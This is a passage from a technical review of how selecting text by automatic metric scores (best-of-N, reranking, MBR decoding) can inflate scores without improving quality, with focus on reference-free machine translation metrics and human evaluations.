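The same thing happens outside translation. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) used GPT-5 to score four responses to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts. The responses came mostly from versions of the same model family. About three quarters of the variance in GPT-5's scores was between prompts, not between responses to the same prompt. The scores' correlation with the reference labels was 0.47 overall but 0.27 within a prompt. Picking the response with the highest score captured 21% of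 the gain that perfect selection would have made over a random choice, while the normal model predicts about 27%. GPT-5 also gave both responses the same score in about two thirds of the pairs, which may explain some of the shortfall.

Candidates from one model also share mistakes. If a model mistranslates *Kater* as "cat" in all 16 samples, choosing among them can't fix the error. The metric then ranks the candidates by smaller differences, such as "sick" versus "ill", and its errors may easily be larger than those differences.

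An error that raises every candidate's score equally can't change which one wins. Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect of shared errors with two equally good options, each equally likely to be estimated 1 point too high or 1 point too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the higher estimate is 0.5 points too high on average. If the two errors always match, the average overstatement is zero. So selection inflates the top score less when the metric misjudges all the candidates alike, but the metric may still be wrong about the whole pool.

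### How can quality fall?

If the metric's errors are independent and normal, the quality of the top-scoring text never falls as the pool grows, but it can fall if the metric gives very high scores to some very bad texts.

Suppose 98% of candidates follow the first normal example, with both standard deviations equal to 1. The other 2% have a flaw that gives them a score of 8 and a quality of −3. They might be fluent sentences containing a claim that is not in the source. Ordinary candidates almost never score as high as 8, so if the pool contains any flawed candidates, one of them will almost always have the top score.

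With 16 candidates, the chance that none has the flaw is $0.98^{16} = 0.724$. The expected quality of the winner is therefore

$$0.724 \times 1.249 + 0.276 \times (-3) \approx 0.08$$

| Candidates | Score, error SD 1 | Quality, error SD 1 | Score, error SD 3 | Quality, error SD 3 | Score, 2% flawed | Quality, 2% flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 3.26 | 0.33 | 1.96 | 0.44 |
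| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 5.58 | 0.56 | 4.02 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 7.93 | 0.79 | 7.41 | −2.37 |

In the flawed example, expected quality peaks at about 0.46 with five candidates. With 19 or more, choosing the top score gives lower expected quality than choosing at random. The score rises throughout, so the developer couldn't detect the decline from the score alone.

Ordinary validation might not make the flaw obvious either. Without the flaw, the metric orders 75% of random pairs correctly, a Kendall's tau of 0.50. With the flaw, it orders 72% correctly, a tau of 0.44, which is still better than many metrics in use.

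Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, explain why a small flaw can matter so much. Rank the texts that a model might produce by their metric score, and let $Q(u)$ be the average quality of the texts at rank $u$, where 0 is the lowest score and 1 the highest. The expected quality of the best of $N$ is

$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

The factor $N u^{N-1}$ is the probability density of the winner's rank, and it concentrates near $u = 1$ as $N$ grows. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores about half the time. Most measures of a metric's accuracy also average over the other 99%.

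Expected quality can therefore fall as $N$ grows only if $Q(u)$ decreases somewhere, meaning that texts with higher scores are worse on average than texts with slightly lower ones. A flaw confined to the top fraction $\delta$ of scores can change expected quality by at most $1 - (1-\delta)^N$ times the full range of quality. For mild flaws, the change stays small until $N$ approaches $1/\delta$. In the example $1/\delta$ is 50, but the flawed texts are so bad that the damage starts at a much smaller $N$. Among 65 combinations of a reward model (a learned scorer of a language model's responses) and a task, Gui and colleagues found only six in which the responses with the top eighth of scores were worse than average, all in code generation.

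### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed error

The flawed example assumes large errors from the start. In practice, the frequency of large errors among the winners depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, define an error as heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx} \Pr(E > x) = \infty \quad \text{for all } t > 0$$

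An error that doesn't meet this condition is light-tailed. Normal errors are light-tailed.

If a text's score is its quality plus an error, a score of 6 might come from a quality of 3 and an error of 3, or from an average quality of 0 and an error of 6. When quality and error both follow the standard normal distribution, the even split is about 8,100 times as likely, because two moderately rare events are far more probable than one extremely rare one. If the error instead follows Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed, the average text with the large error is about 8.5 times as likely as the even split, so a very high score is mostly a sign of a very large error.

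Kwa and colleagues mainly study training a model on a learned reward, but they also analyse selection. They keep only the texts that score above a threshold, then raise the threshold without limit. Both their theorems about selection assume that error and quality are independent.

- If the error is heavy-tailed, the average quality of the texts that remain falls back to the average of all texts. This requires a slightly stronger version of heavy-tailedness, and quality must have a finite mean and a sufficiently lighter tail than the error.
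- If the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential, the average quality of the remaining texts grows without limit, provided that quality has a finite mean and no upper bound.

They call the first outcome "catastrophic Goodhart". The name is rather strong for a result no worse than not selecting at all, though the developer has spent compute on the search and gained nothing.

Keeping the best of $N$ candidates is not quite the same as applying a threshold, so Gui and colleagues analysed it directly, with quality limited to a fixed range. With normal errors, quality keeps rising towards the top of the range as $N$ grows. With Laplace errors, whose tail shrinks exponentially, quality levels off. With heavy tails, it eventually returns to the average. In their simulations with up to 512 candidates, quality rose and then fell when the errors followed a *t* distribution with 2.5 to 6 degrees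 of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512, although in theory it must eventually fall. A developer therefore can't tell from a rising curve whether a larger pool would raise or lower quality.

Whether errors are independent of quality matters at least as much as their tail. If they are independent, a better text is at least as likely to get the top score as a worse one, so choosing the top score can't do worse on average than choosing at random. The fall to −2.37 in the illustration is possible only because the error depends on quality. Every flawed text has a quality of −3 and an error of +11.

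Kwa and colleagues think that real errors depend on quality. The scores of the two reward models they examined mostly had light tails, which suggests that the errors do too. But independent light-tailed errors can't produce the real declines in quality that earlier experiments on reward models had measured. They allow that other reward models may have heavy tails. The 2022 version of COMET can't have heavy tails in the strict sense, because its scores run from 0 to 1, so dependence seems the more likely danger there too. A bounded score can still contain rare errors that are large for its range.

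The dependence can be subtle. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, studied problems whose answers are either right or wrong. Suppose the scores of right answers have the higher mean, $\mu_c > \mu_w$, but the scores of wrong answers vary more, $\sigma_w > \sigma_c$. In small pools the mean matters most and selection helps. In large pools the highest score increasingly comes from the group with the wider spread, even though both groups have normal scores. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

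$$N^* = e^{d^2/2}, \qquad d = \frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sigma_w - \sigma_c}$$

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, this gives about 7 candidates. If the standard deviations differ by 0.25, it gives about 3,000. A small change in how much the metric's scores for bad answers vary can determine whether a developer ever sees the decline. Yano and colleagues offer $N^*$ only as a rough scale, not the exact point where accuracy peaks.

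Translation could have the same problem if a metric scores good translations consistently but bad ones erratically. Erratic scores are most likely for texts unlike the metric's training data, such as empty strings.

### Three causes of inflation

Random error, systematic bias toward some kind of text, and similarity between the metric and the generator can each inflate the top score, and all three may inflate the same score.

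Random error has no connection with the quality of the text or any recognisable feature of it. Scoring the text again with the same metric doesn't remove it, but a different metric would make different random errors, so averaging over several metrics reduces them. Arbuzov gives the variance of the average error of $k$ judges as

$$\sigma_E^2 \left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right]$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. Take four metrics whose errors each have a standard deviation of 3, and choose among 100 candidates as before. With uncorrelated errors, using the average score instead of a single metric raises the winner's expected quality from 0.79 to 1.39. With a correlation of 0.8 it reaches only 0.85. Metrics that share training data or a pretrained model may be closer to the second case.

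A metric with a systematic preference overrates texts that have a certain feature. Prism-src overrates predictable wording, which is why it scored "one powerful cat" above a correct translation. Testing on more sentences gives a more precise estimate of such an error but doesn't average it out, because the error consistently favours the same kind of text.

The loss in quality depends on which feature the metric favours. Suppose half of 100 candidates use British spelling, which doesn't affect quality, but the metric gives them such a large bonus that one of them always wins. The developer is in effect choosing from 50 candidates instead of 100. In the first normal example, that lowers the winner's expected quality only from 1.77 to 1.59. A bonus for leaving out a difficult clause would do far more harm. A metric's average accuracy can hide this difference. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises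 in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a predictor that is accurate on average but whose top-rated option is worth nothing.

A metric's preferences can do more damage when the metric is similar to the generator. If both come from related models or training data, the metric may fail to penalise the mistakes the generator often makes. Agrawal and colleagues found signs of this with GEMBA-MQM, a metric that prompts GPT-4 to list a translation's errors. It often listed no errors in GPT-4's translations where human annotators had marked some. This result covers only one metric and one generator, but it fits other work in which language models overrate their own output.

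If the metric overrates all of a generator's texts equally, their ranking within the pool stays the same and only comparisons with other systems are distorted. The choice of candidate suffers when the metric particularly overrates the generator's common mistakes, because the pool then contains many of them. In the flawed example, raising the share of flawed candidates from 2% to 10% would lower the winner's expected quality with 16 candidates from 0.08 to −2.21, even with the same metric. An experimenter can test for this by using the same metric with an unrelated generator. The inflation should shrink if it comes from similarity between the generator and the metric. If the metric overrates some kind of text in general, it should inflate the scores of any generator that produces that kind of text.

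## What happened when three search procedures were aimed at reference-free metrics?

Deutsch and colleagues used beam search, reranking and greedy extraction to optimise three reference-free metrics, then compared the results with existing translation and summarisation systems. These metrics are popular for practical reasons. Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, note that references are expensive and, for some tasks, such as replying in a conversation, not simple to write. Deutsch and colleagues nevertheless concluded that researchers shouldn't use these metrics to measure progress.

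### The best system under the metric is already known

The argument rests on the equivalence between generators and reference-free metrics, because adding a search to such a metric makes it a generator. Prism-src already contains a translation model. COMET-QE can't write text, so its generator exists only in principle, but reranking approximates it.

If translation researchers ranked their systems by such a metric, they would know in advance that no system could beat one that always outputs the metric's highest-scoring text. They could still raise their scores, but by searching better rather than by building better translation models. Systems that resembled the metric's underlying generator would have an advantage whether or not they translated well. A translation better than the metric's top choice would score lower because it was different. This argument doesn't apply to reference-based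 metrics, because their scores also depend on a human text that the system can't see while translating.

The equivalence doesn't by itself make a metric bad. A bilingual person who reads the source and rates the translation also scores an output given an input, as the metric does. The best system under that person's ratings would always produce the translation they would rate highest, and that would be a good system. The equivalence is a problem only if the metric's highest-scoring texts are worse than their scores imply, which has to be tested by experiment.

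### The experiment

For translation, Deutsch and colleagues used data from WMT 2019, which has human references and the rated outputs of 10 to 20 systems for each of 18 language pairs. For summarisation, they used SummEval, which covers 16 models, and REALSumm, which covers 25. Both contain rated summaries of news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*.

| Metric | Main search | Source of the text | Judged with |
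|---|---|---|---|
| Prism-src | beam search | Prism's own translation model | BLEURT, BLEU, BERTScore |
| COMET-QE | reranking | Facebook's WMT 2019 translation model | BLEURT, BLEU, BERTScore |
| QuestEval | greedy extraction | sentences of the article | ROUGE, BERTScore, QAEval |

BERTScore compares an output with a reference using vectors from a pretrained language model, so a synonym can earn partial credit. QAEval generates questions from a reference summary and checks whether the summary being evaluated answers them. The Facebook model translates only between English and German or Russian, which limited the reranking experiments to four language pairs. Deutsch and colleagues also tried reranking with Prism-src and QuestEval. Most experiments finished within several hours on a single graphics card.

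In every combination, the optimised outputs scored higher on the metric than any existing system. On German–English, the best WMT 2019 submission had a COMET-QE score of 0.347, and reranking reached 0.478. Deutsch and colleagues describe this as a 38% improvement. The percentage doesn't mean much, because COMET-QE's zero point is only the average of its training data, but a gain of 0.131 is still large.

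The reference-based metrics rated the optimised outputs much lower, often as average or worse. BLEURT scored the translations that beam search found for Prism-src as about average. On REALSumm, the greedy QuestEval summaries were among the worst in the collection according to ROUGE-2.

Human references scored below the optimised outputs in all settings, and often below ordinary systems that had not been optimised for these metrics. On German–English, only one submitted system had a lower Prism-src score than the human translations, and nearly all the summarisation models beat the human summaries on QuestEval. In one German sentence, a team defends *mit Mann und Maus*, an idiom for using every means available. The human translation, "And threw everything they had into our defense", scored −4.8 on Prism-src, while the literal "And defended with man and mouse against Mainz" scored −0.4. The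 literal version is wrong, but the human one also leaves out Mainz and adds "our", probably because the translator knew the context. Prism-src scores each sentence without that context, so some penalty for these changes is reasonable.

COMET-QE had less of this bias. Deutsch and colleagues suspect that training explains the difference. Prism-src was trained on the same kind of data as the translation systems, and one component of QuestEval was trained on the same news summaries as the summarisation models, so the metrics and the systems they score may share tendencies that human writers don't have. COMET-QE was trained on human ratings, including ratings of human translations.

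### How much can reference-based scores show?

Nobody rated the optimised outputs, so the evidence that quality lagged behind the scores comes from metrics such as BLEURT and ROUGE. Outputs can be "average according to BLEURT" for several reasons.

For Prism-src, the explanation may be that Prism is an average translator. Running beam search on Prism-src is the same as translating with Prism's model. In *Assessing Reference-Free Peer Evaluation for Machine Translation*, Agrawal, Foster and colleagues (2021) built a larger model of the same design and found that its translations ranked around the median by BLEU for most of the language pairs they tried. So the beam search result shows that a mediocre system can have the best Prism-src score, but not that optimisation made a good system worse.

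The reranking result is also hard to interpret without knowing how the Facebook model's translations would have scored if COMET-QE hadn't reranked them. In the QuestEval test, greedy extraction copies whole sentences, while ROUGE-2 rewards sharing word pairs with a human-written summary, so even a good extract may score poorly. The study also didn't vary how strongly each search optimised the metric, so it can't show over-optimisation, only that the highest-scoring system isn't the best one according to other metrics.

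Deutsch and colleagues also assume that the human text is better than the machine text. That was reasonable for the systems of 2019 but is less safe now. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, looked at WMT campaigns in which annotators marked errors in both the human references and the machine translations. A human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. That year, the two English–German references came 6th and 9th of 19, the English–Spanish one 8th of 15 and the Japanese–Chinese one 2nd of 15. Between 19% and 87% of reference segments contained at least one marked error, depending on the language pair and year. If someone repeated the experiment today, a metric that scored a machine translation above the human one might well be right.

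Errors in a reference can also distort the scores of reference-based metrics. Kim and colleagues replaced names in references with wrong ones and tested five of these metrics. MetricX-24 did best, but it still scored the same translation higher against the corrupted reference than against the clean one 23% of the time.

### The pseudo-reference test

If a reference-free metric hides a generator, then scoring a system with the metric should be much like measuring how closely its output resembles that generator's text. Deutsch and colleagues tested this as follows:

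1. For each input, take the optimised output. This is the pseudo-reference.
2. Score every existing system against the pseudo-references with a reference-based metric, as if a person had written them.
3. Calculate the correlation, across systems, between those scores and the reference-free metric's own scores.

The highest average correlation for Prism-src was 0.95 and for COMET-QE 0.92, both using BERTScore to measure resemblance. For QuestEval, the highest was 0.88, using QAEval.

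| Reference-free metric | Resemblance measured with | Average correlation | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prism-src | BERTScore | 0.95 | 0.80 (English–Russian) |
| Prism-src | BLEURT | 0.86 | 0.16 (French–German) |
| Prism-src | BLEU | 0.85 | 0.47 (French–German) |
| COMET-QE | BERTScore | 0.92 | 0.84 (English–Russian) |
| COMET-QE | BLEU | 0.88 | 0.80 (Russian–English) |
| COMET-QE | BLEURT | 0.83 | 0.61 (English–Russian) |
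| QuestEval | QAEval | 0.88 | 0.86 (SummEval) |
| QuestEval | ROUGE-2 | 0.84 | 0.83 (REALSumm) |
| QuestEval | BERTScore | 0.74 | 0.62 (SummEval) |

Deutsch and colleagues take these correlations as evidence of bias, but they could be high even if the metric had no preference for its own generator's style. Good translations of a sentence tend to resemble each other, so better systems would both score higher on the metric and produce translations closer to any decent pseudo-reference.

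The innocent explanation does have a limit. Let $M$ be a system's reference-free score, $P$ its resemblance to the pseudo-references and $Q$ its true quality. If $M$ and $P$ have nothing in common except that both reflect quality, then

$$r_{MP} = r_{MQ} \times r_{PQ} \le r_{MQ}$$

where each $r$ is a correlation and all are positive. The correlation in the pseudo-reference test can't then exceed the metric's correlation with quality. For English–Czech, Agrawal and colleagues report that Prism-src had a correlation of about 0.87 with human ratings of the WMT 2019 systems. In the pseudo-reference test with BERTScore, the correlation for the same language pair rounds to 1.00. Noise in the human ratings can't explain much of this gap, because BLEU, using human references, reached 0.994 against the same ratings. So where Prism-src disagreed with people about English–Czech systems, it seems to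 have favoured the ones whose output resembled its own.

Other language pairs give weaker evidence of bias. In German–Czech, Prism-src's correlation with human ratings was about 0.99, so a pseudo-reference correlation of 0.98 is no sign of bias. The average pseudo-reference correlations for BLEU and BLEURT, 0.85 and 0.86, are also about what translation quality alone could explain, since Prism-src's average correlation with human ratings was 0.86.

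### Does the bias distort rankings?

Agrawal and colleagues had looked for the same bias a year earlier and found no evidence of a strong one. For each language pair, they used BLEU to find the submitted system whose output was most like their model's own translations and the one whose output was least like them. A biased metric should rank the first system higher than people do and the second lower. Their metric made mistakes in both directions for both kinds of system. They suggest that their model, trained on 39 languages, translates differently from most competitors, so no system's output was similar enough to its translations to benefit much.

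Deutsch and colleagues reply that the bias exists but that Agrawal and colleagues found no evidence that it harms the rankings. This is a fair way to reconcile the results, since a metric can give similar systems a few extra points without changing their order. But the earlier test was rather coarse, because it checked only two systems per language pair and measured similarity by overlapping words.

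Agrawal and colleagues' other results count against the claim that a metric's scores must mislead for any system better than its own generator. They raise the circularity problem, asking why anyone with a reliable scoring model wouldn't use it to translate, and answer that a model can recognise a better translation than it would write. Their mid-ranking model compared systems about as well as BLEU. Among 885 pairs of systems that people rated significantly differently, it ranked 88% correctly with a significant difference in its own scores, against 87% for BLEU. It also ranked more pairs the wrong way round, 61 against 37, because it found significant differences in more pairs.

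Better translation models tend to make better reference-free metrics, although a model can be a useful metric without being the best translator. When Agrawal and colleagues scored English–German systems with a competition-grade translation model instead of the original Prism design, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.730 to 0.913.

At WMT 2025, a team from the University of Amsterdam entered one language model as both a translator and a metric, so it scored its own translations along with everyone else's. Like Prism-src, the metric was the average likelihood that the model assigned to a translation's tokens. Lavie and colleagues report that its system-level agreement with people was 0.466, the lowest of any metric ranked across the 14 language pairs with references. A control that predicted scores from the source text alone got 0.509. Self-preference may not fully explain the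 metric's low agreement, but the result gives little reason to use a generator to grade its competitors.

None of these tests fully resolves the worry about search. Agrawal and colleagues studied systems from 2019 that, as far as anyone reports, had not searched for outputs with high Prism-src scores. A similarity bias too small to change how those systems rank could matter much more once developers start choosing outputs by their scores.

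### Should anyone rank systems without references?

Deutsch and colleagues advise using reference-free metrics only as diagnostics. A researcher might report a summary's probability under a large language model as a rough indication of fluency, but shouldn't try to maximise it, because the language model itself would then be the highest-scoring system. They accept that some properties, such as whether a summary is faithful to its article, don't require a reference. They also approve of quality estimation in its original role, flagging translations that need correction. For comparing systems, they would rather spend money on human references.

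In *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) take nearly the opposite position. They argue that a translation is accurate if it preserves the meaning of the source, so the source should be the main evidence and the reference only an aid. For example, in "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected," the proposal could be either man's. If the reference translator had to choose one reading, or simply chose one, a system that chose the other or kept the ambiguity would lose points without having made a mistake.

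They also found that metrics given both the source and a reference rely mostly on the reference. They took good translations and swapped in either an unrelated source or an unrelated reference. On German–English, COMET's average score fell from 0.890 to 0.846 with the wrong source, but to 0.428 with the wrong reference. Across all their examples, the wrong reference lowered the score more 99.54% of the time. Relying on the reference is less risky in ordinary use than this test suggests, because the reference does then translate the source. But COMET clearly makes little use of the source, and it would probably miss an error that a translation shared with its reference.

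WMT 2025 offers a more direct comparison, because two metrics, MetricX-25 and TASER, took part both with and without references. TASER prompts OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to assess translations. References improved both metrics. At the segment level, TASER's score rose from 0.499 to 0.549 and MetricX-25's from 0.524 to 0.539. The system-level figures are more interesting, because Lavie and colleagues also report them excluding the systems that may have been tuned on metrics.

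| Metric | All systems, with reference | All systems, without | Untuned systems, with reference | Untuned systems, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TASER | 0.846 | 0.833 | 0.840 | 0.836 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.727 | 0.681 | 0.749 | 0.747 |

When the tuned systems are removed, using a reference makes almost no difference. For MetricX-25, the advantage of having a reference shrinks from 0.046 to 0.002. This fits a narrower version of Deutsch and colleagues' argument, in which references matter mainly because some systems have already optimised a metric. However, the comparison covers only two metrics, and the pattern could have another cause.

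Using a reference does not guarantee that a metric is safe from gaming either. The organisers' *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its automatic scores may favour systems that used quality-estimation reranking or MBR decoding, which usually optimises a reference-based metric.

The quality of the reference matters too. Lavie and colleagues compared five language pairs in which human raters ranked the reference alone in first place with three in which they ranked it much lower. The system-level figures for BLEU, chrF and three similar metrics were 0.14 to 0.16 lower where the references were poor. For several language models that judged without references, the figures were up to 0.20 higher on those pairs. The two groups also contain different languages, so reference quality may not explain all of the difference.

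Reference-free evaluation also lets developers test on as many source texts as they can find. Agrawal and colleagues found that increasing the test set from 100 to 800 sentences raised their metric's average correlation with human judgements from 0.720 to 0.807. BLEU's correlation rose about as much, but BLEU would need a human translation for each of the 700 added sentences.

By 2026 the distinction between reference-based and reference-free metrics had blurred. WMT (2026) made references optional for the metrics in its evaluation task, and produced them by having machine translations corrected or by generating and selecting translations automatically. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes building such pseudo-references for 16 language pairs. Seven models translated each document, and a selector led by the reference-free version of MetricX-24 chose among the results.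 Any reference-based metric that uses these texts therefore partly measures agreement with MetricX-24's choices, much as Deutsch and colleagues had described.

Pseudo-references worked better for ranking systems than the theory might suggest. Kanojia and colleagues ranked 30 systems by chrF on 1,363 segments that also had a human translation. The Kendall correlation with the human ranking was 0.83 using the pseudo-references and 0.82 using the human translations. But the bias toward similar systems also appeared. GPT-5.5, which had written 23% of the pseudo-references, got the highest chrF score against them, although human raters placed it eighth.

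## Do people prefer translations chosen by a learned metric?

Deutsch and colleagues had no human ratings of the texts their searches produced, but other groups paid professionals to rate translations chosen by a learned metric. In the early experiments, the raters usually preferred these translations to the output of beam search. By 2024, with a large language model as the translator, most of that advantage had disappeared. Some later experiments found large gains again, but over a weaker baseline.

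### Gains over beam search

In 2021 Freitag and colleagues drew 1,000 samples per sentence from a translation model with 375 million parameters and chose among them by MBR decoding. They compared five utility metrics, including two versions of BLEURT. Nine professional translators then marked the errors under MQM. These are the English–German results, with the newer BLEURT supplying the BLEURT scores:

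| How the translation was chosen | BLEU | BLEURT | MQM penalty (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 34.3 | 71.6 | 2.030 |
| MBR with BLEU | 34.7 | 70.5 | 1.855 |
| MBR with chrF | 34.2 | 71.4 | 2.139 |
| MBR with YiSi | 34.2 | 71.6 | 2.445 |
| MBR with the older BLEURT | 29.2 | 77.1 | 1.571 |
| MBR with the newer BLEURT | 25.4 | 79.0 | 1.661 |
| Human translation | 31.5 | 75.6 | 0.388 |

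The two BLEURT versions cut the penalty by 23% and 18% compared with beam search, and both reductions were significant. The metrics not trained on human ratings (BLEU, chrF and YiSi, which compares word vectors) improved the translations slightly or made them worse. For German–English, the newer BLEURT lowered the penalty from 0.345 to 0.272, but the difference was not significant.

Choosing translations with BLEURT improved their quality but also inflated their BLEURT scores. They scored higher than the human translation, 79.0 to 75.6, even though the professionals gave them more than four times the penalty they gave the human translation. BLEU was wrong in the other direction, falling by nine points on translations that people liked better, because MBR decoding with BLEURT picks less predictable wording. A drop in a lexical metric is therefore weak evidence that selection has made translations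 worse.

Freitag and colleagues (2023) also found that professional translators preferred minimum Bayes risk (MBR) output to beam search output in all four language pairs, regardless of which sampling method generated the candidates. For English–German, the error penalty fell from 1.36 with beam search to as little as 1.04 with MBR.

In that test, all six sampling settings scored at least four BLEURT points above beam search and had a lower MQM penalty. Among the six, however, the setting with the lowest BLEURT score had the best human rating, and the one with the highest score had the worst. A one-point gain over another MBR output was therefore, if anything, a sign of worse translations, even though a four-point gain over beam search was a sign of better ones.

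### Weak candidates and reference-free metrics

Freitag and colleagues' 2021 work also includes two failures. The first involved a smaller, 93-million-parameter translation model. Three professionals rated its English–German translations from 0 to 6. MBR decoding lowered the average rating from 4.31 to 3.55, even though it slightly raised the BLEURT score, from 69.7 to 70.5. With the larger model, MBR decoding had raised the human rating from 4.47 to 4.67.

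The smaller model produced both the candidates and the pseudo-references, so either could have caused the trouble. Freitag and colleagues separated the two by mixing the models. The BLEURT score was 76.2 with the larger model's candidates and the smaller model's pseudo-references, and 73.0 with the reverse combination, so poor candidates seem to lower the score more than poor pseudo-references do. They didn't have people rate the translations from these combinations.

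The second failure came from reranking with a reference-free metric. Choosing among the larger model's 1,000 samples with the 2020 version of COMET-QE raised that metric's score from 36.0 to 60.6, compared with 39.7 for a human translation. But the human rating fell from 4.47 to 4.05 with the 2020 version and to 3.44 with the 2021 version. Some of the chosen translations contained serious errors or were unrelated to the source. MBR decoding has some protection against unrelated translations because they score badly when the other samples serve as references, while reranking depends on the metric alone to reject them.

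*Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* gives a fuller comparison of reranking and MBR decoding. It covers two large models, which had won their WMT 2019 competitions, and two small ones trained on roughly 200,000 sentence pairs each. Reranking chose from up to 200 candidates and MBR decoding from up to 50. The large models' candidates came from nucleus sampling and the small models' from beam search. Annotators rated the translations from 1 to 5. An asterisk marks a significant improvement over beam search.

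| Model and language pair | Beam search | Reranking with COMET-QE | Tuned reranking | MBR with COMET | Tuned reranking, then MBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, English–German | 4.28 | 4.19 | 4.33 | 4.27 | 4.30 |
| Large, English–Russian | 3.62 | 3.25 | 3.65 | 3.66 | 3.72* |
| Small, English–German | 3.68 | 3.67 | 3.90* | 3.79* | 3.83* |
| Small, English–French | 3.92 | 3.63 | 4.05* | 4.05* | 4.09* |

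Reranking with COMET-QE alone got a lower average human rating than beam search in every row, though in one row by only 0.01. Reference-based COMET scored it higher than beam search every time. For English–Russian, the COMET score rose from 0.536 to 0.621 while the human rating fell by 0.37. These candidates didn't come from unrestricted sampling, so a pool full of bad translations can't be the only reason COMET-QE did badly.

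The other three methods usually improved the translations, and the gains were more consistent for the small models. COMET scores didn't reliably show which method was best. In all four rows, a method that used COMET itself had the highest or nearly the highest COMET score, but annotators preferred the top-scoring method in only two.

Experts also marked individual errors in the large models' output, and the results mostly match the first round of ratings. In English–Russian, beam search made 49 critical errors, reranking with COMET-QE made 80, and tuned reranking made 45. The English–German results are less favourable to selection than the paper's general conclusion suggests. On a scale where higher is better, beam search scored 95.66, MBR with COMET scored 94.38, and even the two-stage method scored slightly lower than beam search, at 95.44. Only tuned reranking did better, at 96.20.

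### When the translator is a large language model

In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) repeated the experiment with Gemini 1.0 Pro, a general-purpose language model from Google. They prompted it with five example translations and drew 128 epsilon samples for each segment. Their baseline was greedy decoding with the same model.

The human evaluation covered 400 segments in each of six language pairs: English into German, Hausa, Swahili, Hindi and Malayalam, and Chinese into English. Raters marked errors under MQM. The same person rated every version of a segment, so a strict rater couldn't put one method at a disadvantage.

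No single metric brought a general improvement over greedy decoding. In four cases the raters found the chosen translations significantly worse:

- MBR decoding with MetricX, for Chinese–English
- reranking with MetricX-QE, for English–Malayalam
- reranking with AfriCOMET-QE, a metric for African languages, for English–Swahili
- MBR decoding with IndicCOMET, a metric for Indian languages, for English–Malayalam

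The experiment included 24 such comparisons between a single metric and greedy decoding. If selection made no difference, about one significant decline or fewer would be expected at the usual 5% level, so the four declines are unlikely to be due to chance. Yet two learned metrics, MetricX and XCOMET-XXL, rated these same translations significantly better than greedy decoding. Human raters did prefer translations chosen with several metrics at once to those from greedy decoding.

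The automatic scores, averaged over 14 language pairs including the six that people rated, roughly indicate the size of the gap. Lower is better for MetricX and higher is better for the others. CometKiwi23-XXL is reference-free, so it was used for reranking. The other metrics were used for MBR decoding.

| Chosen by | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi23-XXL | COMET22 | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
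| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 76.8 | 85.2 | 57.2 |
| MetricX | 0.656 | 85.5 | 79.0 | 84.9 | 50.3 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 80.8 | 85.0 | 50.4 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 1.43 | 86.6 | 85.5 | 85.2 | 51.7 |
| COMET22 | 1.40 | 84.7 | 79.3 | 87.4 | 55.3 |
| chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 77.6 | 85.7 | 58.6 |

Choosing translations by MetricX removed more than half of the errors, as measured by MetricX itself. The chosen translations also scored higher than greedy decoding on XCOMET-XXL and CometKiwi23-XXL, but slightly lower on COMET22 and almost seven points lower on chrF. The table alone supports two explanations. Either selection by MetricX found better translations with unusual wording, as selection by BLEURT did in 2021, or it found translations with errors that MetricX misses, some of which the related metrics also miss. The human ratings favour the second explanation for this model.

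Kovacs and colleagues also checked how well each metric's scores matched the MQM penalties of individual translations. With pseudo-references, as in MBR decoding, MetricX had a Kendall correlation of 0.289 for Chinese–English and 0.089 for English–German. Ignoring ties, this means it ordered about 64% and 54% of pairs of translations correctly. No single metric got above 0.34 in any language pair, and the highest correlation for English–Hindi was 0.108.

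These figures are probably somewhat too low, because one person's MQM score is noisy and most of the translations in the sample had already been selected, which leaves less variation for a metric to detect. They also don't predict where selection fails. MetricX had its highest correlation in Chinese–English, where the translations it selected were significantly worse than those from greedy decoding.

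### Why did the gains disappear?

Kovacs and colleagues suspect that translation models have become too good to benefit from having a metric choose their translations. In all six language pairs, raters preferred Gemini's greedy output to the human reference, most clearly for fluency. If the earlier gains came mainly from smoother wording and better style, an already fluent model has little left to gain, and the metric's mistakes about meaning start to outweigh any remaining improvement.

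One of their examples comes from a Chinese review of an online purchase. The buyer phones to ask whether an order has shipped, and the seller says it hasn't but will go out in the afternoon. Greedy decoding translated this correctly, with one small fluency error. MBR decoding with either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL chose a version in which the sellers "don't have it in stock yet", which the rater penalised by 10 points for accuracy. MetricX predicted less error for the wrong version (0.259 points) than for the right one (0.659). The wrong version reads well and is something a seller might plausibly say.

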